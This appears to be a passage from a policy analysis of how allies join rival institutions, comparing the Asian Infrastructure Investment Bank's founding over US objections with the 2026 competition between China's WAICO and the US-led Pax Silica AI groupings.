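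To test the argument, Davis and Pratt collected data on 231 organisations with an economic purpose from 1949 to 2014. They excluded organisations that any state may join, as well as regional ones outside a state's own region. For each year, they recorded whether each state belonged to each remaining organisation. It did in 36.9% of cases. They compared membership with formal alliances, accounting for trade, income, regime type and other differences.

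A state allied with about 42% of an organisation's members was six percentage points more likely to belong than a state allied with the average 15%. An alliance with the member with the largest economy added 12 points. Davis and Pratt also estimated that alliances explained membership or non-membership better than trade did in 44% of cases, and that trade was the better explanation in the other 56%. When they counted only ties with the member with the largest economy, the share for alliances rose to 56%.

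These are correlations, and some factor that Davis and Pratt did not measure might lead states both to form alliances and to join the same organisations. They partly addressed this by looking at 68 states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in one year. These states tended to join their new allies' organisations and avoid their former allies' organisations.

Several results suggest that alliances would have less influence on whether states join an agreement to limit AI. The effect was smallest for environmental organisations, and Davis and Pratt think this is because rules that restrict harmful activities offer few ways to reward allies. A limit on AI development is more like those rules than like a development bank. Alliances also explained only about 30% of democracies' decisions, compared with 51% for other states, and many of America's closest allies are democracies. Alliances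 had no significant effect on whether members later left, though departures were so rare that the data could easily have missed an effect.

Davis and Pratt measured whether states join organisations their allies belong to. They did not measure whether states avoid organisations that an ally opposes from outside, which is a larger gap when applying the study to holdouts. An American ally with few allies among the members of a Chinese-led body would be less likely to join it even if Washington had no objection. Its absence would fit Davis's theory without showing that American pressure worked.

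### Building a rival and joining both

A dissatisfied state can go beyond staying outside and build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. Morse and Keohane (2014) called this competitive regime creation, as Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Guey and colleagues interpret China's proposal for WAICO this way. They wrote in June 2026, a month before WAICO was founded, so they relied on its announced design.

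They also classified the entry rules of 15 international AI institutions and documents. Four, including WAICO, were meant to be open to every state, while another four expected members to share certain values, such as democracy and human rights. A body that admits every state cannot use entry to reward friends or punish rivals, so if WAICO keeps to its announced design, political alignment can influence only which states want to join.

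Rival institutions also let states hedge, which means keeping ties with both powers so as not to depend on either. A state can join China's organisation to get training and America's to get chips, which gives each power a reason to improve its offer. Hedging is easiest with cooperation bodies because they require little of their members. It is much harder when market rules contradict each other, and a state cannot stop training frontier models under one agreement while helping to build them under another. If many states belong to both groupings, neither grouping can put much pressure on outsiders by pointing to how many members it has.

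### What would an ally do if its patron objected?

A state's patron is a more powerful ally that it relies on for protection. Suppose one of the ten states is the patron of three others, stays outside the agreement and objects to it. It can reduce the payoffs of allies that join by a total of 1.8. The other six states have already joined, and each member still lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.3. An ally that joined alone would get 7 − 2.5 − 1.8 = 2.7, compared with 4.2 outside, so it stays out. If all three joined, they would share the punishment and each would get 9 − 2.5 − 0.6 = 5.9, while any one that backed out would get 5.6. It is therefore stable for all three to stay out or for all three to join. If the patron could impose the full 1.8 on each ally that joined, all three would stay out.

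Strong pressure from a patron can also make a state less willing to join. In 1980, after strong American pressure, Mexico declined to join the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. The political scientist Dale Story attributed the decision partly to the Mexican president's wish to show his independence.

The explanations lead to different expectations about an ally whose patron objects:

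| Reason for joining or staying out | What the ally does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear (Walt) | Stays out if the institution's leading state threatens it and its patron protects it | The most threatened allies stay out, whatever they could earn by joining |
| Gain (Schweller) | Joins if the institution offers more than its patron does | Joiners expect contracts, funds or influence, and lose interest if these fail to appear |
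| Numbers (Farrell and Saloner) | Waits, then joins once enough others have | One ally's decision quickly leads to others |
| Go-it-alone power (Gruber) | Joins reluctantly | Joiners opposed the institution at first and depend on its members' markets |
| Alignment (Davis) | Usually stays out, especially if the alliance is close | Alliances predict membership even among states with similar trade |
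| Hedging | Joins, and keeps or strengthens its ties with its patron | The same states belong to both sides' institutions and avoid firm commitments to either |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same ally. A sudden rush of new members is weak evidence of a tipping point by itself, because a deadline for becoming a founding member would also produce one. Stronger evidence would be governments refusing to join until a particular ally did, then changing their minds even though the institution's terms had stayed the same.

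## Did US allies join China's development bank over American objections?

Seventeen treaty allies of the United States became founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2015, although Washington had tried to keep its allies out. Member governments provide capital, and the bank borrows against it to lend for roads, power stations, water systems and similar projects. China proposed the bank, hosts it and has the most votes. The founding of this cooperation body is probably the clearest recent case of American allies joining an institution that the United States opposed.

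### From proposal to founding

Xi Jinping, China's leader, proposed the bank in October 2013 during a state visit to Indonesia. China had long complained that it had too little say in the existing development banks. It had about 5.5% of the votes in the Asian Development Bank, while Japan and the United States had about 13% each. Faude and Parizek, writing for E-International Relations, argue that China founded its own bank mainly to pressure defenders of the status quo at the World Bank, where a reform of voting shares had given China less than it wanted.

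In May 2014, China asked Western donors whether they would join its development bank. They showed little enthusiasm, so China concentrated on Asian countries and possible creditors in the Middle East, according to the Asian Century Institute (2015). The United States lobbied Australia, South Korea, Britain and other European countries not to become founders. The US Treasury called the bank a deliberate effort to undercut the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, and a way to pull Southeast Asia into China's orbit. In public, the White House said it doubted that the bank would match the World Bank's governance or its environmental and social safeguards.

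Twenty-one countries signed a memorandum in Beijing on 24 October 2014 to set up the bank. They included India, Singapore and two American allies, the Philippines and Thailand. Australia and South Korea had shown interest but did not sign. New Zealand and Luxembourg later became the first Western countries to apply.

Britain announced on 12 March 2015 that it would apply too. An American official complained to the *Financial Times* of a trend toward "constant accommodation of China" and said that Britain had not consulted Washington. The British government replied that its finance minister, George Osborne, had discussed the matter with the US Treasury Secretary for months. Within days, France, Germany and Italy had reportedly agreed to join. Devex's *After UK, other European heavyweights reportedly joining AIIB* called this the "snowball effect" that Australian experts had predicted. South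 Korea and Australia applied by the 31 March deadline for becoming founders. *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, a brief published that day by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, described the allies' decisions as a rare rebuke to the Obama administration.

Fifty countries signed the bank's charter on 29 June 2015. Business Standard reported that the other seven prospective founders, including Denmark, the Philippines and Thailand, were still waiting for domestic approval. All 57 had signed by the end of the year. The charter needed ratification by ten states holding half of the initial capital. It took effect on 25 December, when 17 states holding 50.1% had ratified it. Seven American allies held about 17 of those 50.1 percentage points. Without them, the bank would have had to wait for other large shareholders, such as India and Russia,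 to ratify.

The main absentees were Japan and the United States. More than half of America's NATO allies were also not founders, though none of these had an economy as large as Japan's. The Diplomat's *Why US Allies Are Happy to Join China's AIIB* (2015) overlooked them when it asked why Japan alone among American allies had stood with Washington.

| American allies in 2015 | Founding members | Joined later | Outside in 2026 |
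|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members (27, besides the United States) | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific allies with defence treaties (5) | 4 | 0 | 1 (Japan) |

The eight NATO allies still outside the bank are Albania, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Several of them depend heavily on American protection against Russia, which might explain their absence, but they are also small economies that do little business in Asia. Poland is just as exposed to Russia, yet it was a founding member.

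### What did joining offer, and what did it cost?

Founders could help write the charter, which negotiators completed in five meetings between November 2014 and May 2015. Each founder also received 600 extra votes. Brazil and Kenya each hold $5 million of shares, but Brazil has 1,937 votes to Kenya's 1,337 because it is a founder. Each share costs $100,000 and carries one vote, so a country would need $60 million of shares to get 600 votes.

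Governments had commercial reasons too. South Korea's finance ministry expected membership to help Korean companies win infrastructure contracts. The bank's charter lets companies from any country bid for work it finances, which makes this a weaker reason for joining. Britain wanted Chinese investment in nuclear power and hoped to make London a centre for trading China's currency. The charter guaranteed neither, so Britain was relying on the Chinese government's goodwill. Germany's finance minister said his country wanted to help the bank set high standards.

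Members pay a fifth of the price of their shares in cash and promise the rest in case the bank cannot meet its debts. Britain's $3.05 billion of shares therefore required about $611 million in cash. Joining also displeased the United States, which publicly opposed the bank and pressed countries to stay out (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, *In-Group Punishment in International Relations*). But the United States announced no penalty for joining, and it had few suitable ones to choose from. It could vote against World Bank loans to countries that defied it, but Britain, Germany and Australia do not borrow from the World Bank. Threatening to weaken a military alliance over a development bank would have been disproportionate. Callaghan and Hubbard (2016) concluded that Washington had handled the matter poorly and damaged its own credibility.

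Members also accepted a large Chinese vote. According to Forum Macao, China began with 30.34% of the shares and 26.06% of the votes. Higashikokubaru (2015) calculated that China's share of the votes was slightly more than Japan and the United States had together in the Asian Development Bank. According to the AIIB's filings with American regulators, the most important decisions, such as suspending a member, need the support of two-thirds of the governors, holding at least three-quarters of the votes. China can block these decisions alone but cannot pass them without wide support. Admitting a new member takes only a majority of governors holding a majority of the votes, so China could not keep the United States out alone.

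China probably got this veto because Japan and the United States did not join. If other members had held about 49,000 more votes at the founding, China's share would have been below a quarter. Germany has almost that many votes, and Japan would have been entitled to more shares than Germany because it had a larger economy and would have joined as an Asian member. Japan's entry alone would have denied China the veto, unless China had bought extra shares or the founders had changed the rules. China's finance ministry said in 2015 that new members would gradually dilute China's share. Membership has nearly doubled since then, but most newcomers bought few shares, and China still has about 26% of the votes.

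### Why did so many join within a few weeks?

Wang followed countries' decisions from the October 2014 memorandum to the March 2015 deadline, using two statistical models. A probit model estimates how likely a country is to join in a given period. A Cox model estimates which characteristics bring the decision forward, by comparing countries that are still outside at the same moment. Countries were more likely to join if:

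- their neighbours had already joined;
- they were less democratic;
- they belonged to other organisations led by China;
- they were under-represented in the existing financial institutions.

The finding about neighbours is evidence that when one country joined, its neighbours became more likely to join. Both models account for a general rush to join before the deadline, so the deadline alone should not have produced this result. But neighbours often have similar economies and infrastructure needs, and China may have lobbied them at the same time, so they might have joined one after another without influencing each other much.

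Most Western founders do not fit Wang's description, because they were democracies with plenty of votes in the existing banks. In *Contesting Contested Multilateralism*, Knoerich and Urdinez tried to explain why these countries joined, using interviews with policymakers, government statements and regressions. They argue that China created Western demand for membership. China needed rich countries because the bank would otherwise have been a small group of Asian debtors, so it courted them and gave them a say in the bank's design. Western governments then consulted each other more intensively about joining, and the decision to join spread among them.

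The two studies broadly agree on the effect of earlier joiners but disagree about what the bank was for. Wang takes the results as support for the theory of contested multilateralism, in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions challenge them by building or joining others. Knoerich and Urdinez think Western involvement turned the bank from a challenger to the existing development banks into one that fitted in among them. Both could be right about different members, since Wang's findings are averages over all countries, while Knoerich and Urdinez set out to explain the Western members.

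Neither result shows how much American pressure mattered. Davis and Pratt's broader study, whose data end in 2014, found that states tend to join organisations their allies belong to. That could explain both why Western countries hesitated in 2014, when few of them had joined, and why they rushed to join in 2015, since Britain's decision gave the other Europeans an ally inside the bank. Britain's decision may also have reduced the risk of punishment, because Washington could more easily punish one ally than a dozen at once.

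Australia and South Korea are the best evidence for a tipping point. Both showed interest in 2014, held back while the United States lobbied them, and applied after Britain and the large European economies had applied. Callaghan and Hubbard describe the two as economically tied to China but necessarily sensitive to American strategic concerns. However, the number of countries joining may not be all that changed their minds. Negotiators had not finished the charter, and a bank with Britain and Germany as members seemed likely to be better run than the one China had offered in 2014.

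The deadline cannot explain why some countries joined later, when they could no longer become founders. In March 2017, the bank approved 13 more applicants, including Belgium, Canada, Hungary and Ireland, bringing its approved membership to 70 (AIIB, 2017). The Express Tribune's *Canada to apply to join China-backed AIIB* (2016) described Canada as seeking a balance between its American ally and China, its second-largest trading partner. Canada seems to have been hedging, seeking better relations with Beijing without giving up anything in its alliance with Washington.

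### The bank after ten years

The bank has lasted, at least by the usual measures. It had 111 approved members in July 2026, according to the AIIB (2026), and in 2025 it approved $10.6 billion for 57 projects. No Western member has left. The United States has stayed out under three presidents, though it could apply at any time because membership is open to all World Bank members.

At first, the AIIB relied heavily on older banks. In June 2018, it was financing 67% of its projects jointly with other institutions, including the World Bank. By November 2020, the share had fallen to 54%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2021). Joint projects let a new bank with few staff lend quickly, but they also tied it to the institutions that Washington accused it of undercutting.

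The bank's most serious dispute with a Western member began in June 2023, when Bob Pickard, the Canadian who ran its communications, resigned and said that members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. The bank denied this. On 14 June, Canada halted all government-led activity at the bank and ordered a review. In the Government of Canada's *Remarks for the Deputy Prime Minister regarding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2023), Chrystia Freeland refused to rule out any outcome. She linked the decision to a wider effort by democracies to depend less on authoritarian governments. In December, she extended the review to include consultations with other countries.

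Canada has neither left the bank nor resumed its role there. The Government of Canada's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* still describes the halt as lasting "until further notice". Western Standard reports that the finance ministry refuses to release the results of the review and that Canada has kept about $159.2 million in shares bought with public money. Canada seems to have withheld its last payment, since that amount is four-fifths of the cash it would owe on its full subscription, and it has about 2,000 fewer votes than that subscription would normally carry. Meanwhile, Canada's relations with Beijing have improved. In April 2026, officials from the two countries held the first meeting of a new financial working group, set up after Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to China in January.

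Canada was the only Western member to freeze its participation. It still counts among the bank's 111 members, which suggests how easily a member can withdraw its support without leaving.

Pickard renewed his criticism in January 2026, when Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese finance official, became the bank's president. In *I Fled Beijing's AIIB Alleging CCP Influence*, he argues that her earlier work in a party-linked political advisory body shows that the bank is extending Chinese influence. He has an obvious interest in being right, and a president's career does not prove that the party decides on loans. But both of the bank's presidents have been Chinese, and its directors do not work full time at its Beijing headquarters, whereas the World Bank's directors work full time in Washington. Members other than China therefore have less opportunity to monitor the management.

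### Did Western members raise the bank's standards?

The AIIB turned out to be much more conventional than the American objections suggested. American University's *Tamar Gutner, The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2025), a summary of Gutner's book, describes the AIIB as a liberal international organisation that officials and development-bank experts designed to reflect existing norms.

Western governments like to claim some of the credit for the bank's design. According to Gabusi, the bank's first president, Jin Liqun, acknowledged that the Europeans had brought in the governance structures of existing development banks. But Jin had good reason to say so, since this flattered some of his largest shareholders and reassured anyone who worried about Chinese control. Knoerich and Urdinez provide better evidence, having concluded from interviews and documents that Western members changed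 the bank's design.

The timing suggests that this influence began before most Western countries joined. They applied in March 2015 and the charter was finished in May, which left little time to rewrite a draft that differed radically from what they wanted. China already had a reason to offer them familiar terms because, as Faude and Parizek point out, the bank could not be sure of attracting members while the United States campaigned against it. If China adopted ordinary standards to win over Western governments, their ability to refuse membership gave them influence over the bank.

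China also had other reasons to adopt high standards. The bank raises money by selling bonds, and a good credit rating makes borrowing cheaper. Projects shared with the World Bank had to meet the World Bank's standards. American criticism may have helped too, because Washington's public accusations of low standards gave the bank more to gain by proving them wrong. It is therefore hard to say how different the AIIB would have been with only Asian and Middle Eastern members. The Western members deserve some credit, but probably less than they claim.

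### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The AIIB shows that American allies will join a Chinese-led institution over American objections when they give up little by joining, the benefits are attractive and other allies join too. An AI body that offered training, funds or computing power could appeal to them in much the same way, and WAICO is the obvious candidate.

Allies could face a much more serious threat of American punishment for joining an AI body, though. Washington had no proportionate penalty for joining the AIIB in 2015, but it can now restrict exports of advanced chips, and American companies build the most capable AI models. A government that expected to lose access to either might refuse to join even if the AI body offered it much more than the AIIB did. Whether the threat worked would depend on how many allies joined together and how much business American companies were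 prepared to lose.

Allies also had unusual bargaining power in 2015. China needed their money and their reputations, so it let them help write the rules. It would have less reason to make concessions in an AI organisation that could run on Chinese funds and serve mainly developing countries. Countries that supply something China lacks, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, would have more bargaining power.

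The AIIB is a poor precedent for agreements to limit AI development, because its founders did not have to stop doing anything. A loan for a bridge in Bangladesh also works just as well if the United States lends nothing, whereas a limit on frontier models would work less well if the United States did not take part. The bank is not much of a guide to market-access rules either, although borrowers do meet its required environmental and social standards because they want the money.

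Finally, the bank did not deal in military technology. Sharing the cost of a railway with China reveals few secrets, but joint work on advanced AI could expose model weights, security methods or the weaknesses of government systems. Canada froze its participation in the AIIB over suspicions of Chinese Communist Party influence, even though the bank mostly finances infrastructure, and would have much stronger reasons to worry about an organisation that handled frontier models.

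## Are states choosing between the Chinese and American AI groupings?

In February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined. China signed, but so did Canada, France, Germany and most other NATO members, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the European Union. The statement called for open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI but contained no specific commitments. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In his speech at the summit, J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, criticised excessive regulation and warned governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian states.

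Close American allies will sign a text alongside China even when the United States rejects it, as they did at the Paris AI summit. But signing there was easy because an American ally hosted the summit, signatories gave up nothing, and the United States threatened no penalty. Signing also did not commit a country to a Chinese grouping. Australia, India, Japan and South Korea all signed and later joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains.

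Governments face a harder choice over WAICO, the organisation China founded in July 2026, because American officials have drafted a letter telling their partners not to belong to both WAICO and the American grouping.

### Who has joined WAICO?

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. No country announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counted another 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also named Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan.

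UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support gave the new body some respectability among governments that might otherwise have seen it as purely Chinese.

The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that nine more countries had signed by the middle of August. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight of them: Dominica, which signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, which signed the following day. China counts all 38 signatories as founding members.

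None of the signatories named in these accounts belongs to NATO or has an Asia-Pacific defence treaty with the United States. The United States has made at least three of them major non-NATO allies: Pakistan in 2004, Brazil in 2019 and Kenya in 2024. This lesser status makes it easier to buy American weapons but carries no promise of defence. Brazil also belongs to the 1947 Rio Treaty, in which countries of the Americas promise to help each other against attack, but it does not plan its defence with the United States as NATO members do. Georgia has no American guarantee, but in 2008 NATO promised that it would eventually become a member.

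The remaining signatories are unlikely to include many close US allies. Reuters' figures account for 28 of the first 29 countries, so at most one more could be from outside Africa and Asia. Southeast Asia is less clear, because Thailand and the Philippines have defence treaties with the United States. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, writes that most members of ASEAN, the region's 11-country association, were among the first 29, which signed in July. Brunei and Vietnam signed later, and Singapore belongs to the American grouping. If Magliveras is right, at least six of the other eight members signed in July, and Thailand and the Philippines could be the two that did not.

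### What does the treaty require?

WAICO's members accept few obligations. According to Magliveras's article-by-article account, the agreement covers only civilian AI. The organisation is supposed to match countries that need AI products with countries that supply them, help members build skills, encourage open-source development, and coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards. He describes no provision that would require a member to stop building any kind of AI system. The work on standards could matter most if members later write the resulting standards into their market rules.

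Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if its Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It may earn revenue from its projects. A member can leave on a year's written notice but must still pay what it owes.

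Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no conditions, but the Council has to approve each application and could refuse one. The Council consists of all the members and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. The table shows what these rules imply when nobody abstains.

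| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that can block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that 13 votes could pass a decision in an organisation of 29 members, and a single vote in an organisation of three. But 13 of 20 states present is 65%, just short of two-thirds, and one of two is only half. His figures would be right if one of the states present abstained and the Council followed the usual practice in international organisations of not counting abstaining states as voting.

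These rules give China less formal power than it has in the AIIB, where it can block the most important decisions alone. In WAICO, it would need a dozen other members to vote with it to block a decision at a full meeting of 38. Most of its influence will probably come from hosting the secretariat, paying for programmes and supplying most of the technology. A government that relies on Chinese training and computing power is unlikely to vote against China often.

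### Is WAICO's treaty in force?

WAICO's agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, compared with ten for the AIIB's charter. This low threshold prevents reluctant states from delaying the organisation, but it also lets a few members make the first decisions. If only three states had ratified when the Council first met, two of them could outvote the third on how much each member pays and which applicants to admit. Magliveras points out that nobody can know when the other signatories will ratify, and that WAICO's future would be in doubt if few of them did.

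China was the first state to ratify the agreement. Its foreign ministry announced the decision by the national legislature's standing committee on 9 November, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). On 18 November, the Russian news outlet Vesti (2026) reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of ratifications. Acceptance binds a state in the same way as ratification.

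Two ratifications are known, one short of the number required. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement enters into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. It names no third state that has ratified. The treaty may have been in force by the end of November, but this is unconfirmed.

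The same uncertainty makes WAICO's growth harder to interpret. It had 38 signatories in both August and November. The membership rules are a simpler explanation for this than a loss of interest. Seven of the eight identifiable latecomers signed on 31 July, which looks like the closing date for founding members. Countries that missed it would have to apply to the Council, which won't exist until the treaty is in force.

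### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Members sign a non-binding declaration rather than ratify a treaty, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to The Next Web. Reuters says the declaration is meant to steer members towards joint projects and export controls, and eventually to make them less dependent on adversaries for minerals, chips and AI models.

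The AI Opportunity Statement requires even less. Thirty-five countries signed it in June 2026, including members of Pax Silica and others that wanted to align their AI work with Washington. According to Reuters, the signatories symbolically agreed on a "common purpose" and "shared vision" with the United States. Signing it suggests that a government sympathizes with the United States or wants to please it, but does not give the United States a promise it could hold that government to.

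The American grouping became somewhat more definite on 15 November, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sets out a shared understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection. It also reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce members' own policies for protecting them. That could include helping another member stop chip smuggling, though the declaration sets no penalty for refusing.

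The ten also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation along the supply chain;
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI systems.

(The declaration calls AI "super intelligence", because President Trump ordered the American government to rename it, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains.)

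America's nine partners have much closer security ties to Washington than the known members of WAICO do. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. Israel and Qatar are major non-NATO allies, India and the United Arab Emirates are designated major defence partners, and Singapore gives American forces access to its bases. Davis's theory of international clubs would predict this pattern, since the United States chose the founders and could favour its friends. But several of the nine also have something the supply chain needs, such as South Korea's memory chips or Japan's chipmaking materials. Nine countries are too few to tell whether security ties or supply-chain strengths mattered more.

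### The letter that tells countries to choose

In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter urged them to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It said that signing Pax Silica's declaration was a commitment incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Countries that also joined the Chinese framework would lose their place in the American one.

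The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the State Department meant to send it or whether the text would change first. On 19 August, The Next Web reported that Washington still had not sent it. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The leak may still have had an effect, because governments learned that joining both groupings might have consequences, while the United States remained free not to carry out the threat.

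The wording would also allow a government to argue that WAICO and Pax Silica do not duplicate each other, because WAICO trains officials while Pax Silica secures mineral supplies. The government could add that WAICO expects almost nothing of its members and so cannot conflict with what the United States expects. The American demand would be more persuasive if WAICO adopted technical standards that American products did not meet. Partners may also wonder why they should avoid a Chinese-led organisation when the United States agreed in September to hold its own AI dialogue with China.

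Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groupings when the draft leaked. It had joined Pax Silica in June, and the United States promoted it as the first member from Central Asia, with large reserves of critical minerals. Weeks later, the Kazakh government published its plan to become a founding member of WAICO and invited comments until 15 July, the day before the signing. It said it was joining to gain access to other countries' experience, get help building its own AI skills, and narrow the technological gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Because the plan was public, American diplomats had a chance to object before Kazakhstan signed.

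The Kazakh embassy in Washington did not answer Reuters' questions about the letter. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had already attended the conference in Shanghai, praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, KBC reported. Kazakhstan is clearly hedging. It borders both China and Russia, and has long tried to keep good relations with them and the West.

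The United States would also find it difficult to make an example of Kazakhstan, which it wanted in Pax Silica for its minerals. Expelling Kazakhstan would hurt the supply chain that Pax Silica exists to secure. The threat of expulsion should work better on countries that need American technology but supply little in return. But WAICO's training and cheap technology are often most useful to those same countries.

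If Washington did insist, Kazakhstan could compromise without leaving either group. Signing WAICO's agreement does not make it a full member, so it could put off ratification. It would lose nothing by doing so, and the delay would attract much less attention than a withdrawal. China might not mind much, since it could still count Kazakhstan among the founders.

### What does each side have to offer?

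Advanced chips are the most valuable thing the United States can grant or refuse, but joining Pax Silica does not guarantee a supply of them, because the American government still decides which exports to allow. In the summer of 2026, the United States relaxed its restrictions on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates supported it in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline listed beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The headline links the change to that support, not to membership of an AI grouping. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* argues that the test of the new declaration will be whether partners' access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure changes.

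China cannot match the American offer on chips, but it can put pressure on Pax Silica's members by restricting exports of materials they need. According to Hindustan Times, China does around 60% of rare-earth mining, 90% of processing and 94% of magnet manufacturing. It has suspended some of its export controls on rare earths and battery materials until 10 January 2027, and could let them resume after that. A country that joins Pax Silica to depend less on China will still depend on it for years while new mines and refineries are built, so it has good reason not to provoke Beijing in the meantime.

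The American offer of investment is still vague. Reuters says that members of Pax Silica have access to shared opportunities to invest in AI projects. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times is a little-known website, and the article also questions how Washington would pay for them. Even if fully financed, the fund would be small compared with the AIIB, which approved more than 40 times as much in 2025 alone. WAICO has no large fund to offer either, since it relies on contributions, gifts and project earnings.

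The United States can also withhold AI models. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which showed other governments that their access to a frontier model could depend on a US decision. Model controls can take effect faster than chip controls because a chip keeps working after delivery, whereas most customers use frontier models over the internet and the developer can cut them off at once.

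The threat to cut off access to American models is useful only while other countries depend on them and have no good substitute. A country that lost access could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, which would be perhaps six months behind. That lag might hardly matter for translation or office work, but it could matter a great deal for defending computer networks, where an attacker might have the newer model. Each time the United States uses the threat, it also gives friendly governments a reason to develop or buy AI that Washington cannot turn off.

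Chinese open-weight models have spread widely without WAICO's help. The Next Web, citing the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed three billion downloads in six months. Downloads in 2026 were 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama. These counts exaggerate Qwen's following to some degree, because automated systems may download the same model many times. The counts also don't show which countries users live in. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Chinese models are the usual choice for people who want to run a model themselves.

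A published model does not reward a country for joining WAICO, though, because people in non-member countries can download it too. China would have more bargaining power if it shared its best models only with friendly countries. According to Reuters, Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to some leading Chinese models. Exempting WAICO members could make membership more valuable, but the restrictions would also give countries the same reason to distrust Chinese technology that American controls give them to distrust American technology.

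Countries also need hardware to run open-weight models. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so loading one copy would take at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each. More compressed versions need fewer chips, but serving millions of people takes many copies. A government that chooses Chinese models may therefore still want American chips to run them, which is another reason to stay on good terms with both sides.

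China's most specific offer is 5,000 places in AI courses for developing countries, according to state media. The Next Web notes that nobody has independently confirmed the figure. Divided among the other 37 signatories of WAICO, that would be about 135 places each, which could make a real difference to a small ministry in Togo or Dominica but very little to Brazil. According to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*, WAICO also sets no conditions about political systems or values, which matters to governments that expect Western-led groups to exclude them.

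### Have countries taken sides?

Most states have joined neither grouping. If Kazakhstan is still the only country in both, WAICO and Pax Silica together have 62 members, less than a third of the UN's 193. The total would still be below half if it included every country that signed only the AI Opportunity Statement. A government that has joined neither may be waiting to see what each one provides, or it may not have been invited to Pax Silica and may see no hurry to join WAICO.

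The two groupings share fewer members than chance would predict. If 38 countries had joined one and 25 the other at random, about five would belong to both. This suggests that the two attract different countries, but not that American pressure keeps them apart, since most of the signatures came before the letter leaked. Pax Silica seeks members with money, technology or minerals, while WAICO appeals mainly to developing countries, so few governments would have been obvious candidates for both.

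The absence of NATO members from WAICO is similarly weak evidence. They could be staying out because Washington wants them to, because they distrust China, or because a body that trains officials from developing countries has little to teach them. Magliveras thinks the European Union will never be interested because it already has an AI law. That seems too strong, since WAICO members can keep whatever AI laws they like, but he is probably right that European governments see little need for WAICO. To show that American pressure worked, one would need to find a government that wanted to join but gave up the idea after a warning.

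Four months is also a short time. Four months after the AIIB's founding memorandum, no large Western economy had applied to join, but Britain and several others applied within the next month. WAICO seems less likely to see such a rush. Unlike the bank, it does not need to sell bonds, and its charter was finished before the first 29 countries signed it, so latecomers have less influence over the terms.

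## Can a powerful non-member block or hollow out an agreement?

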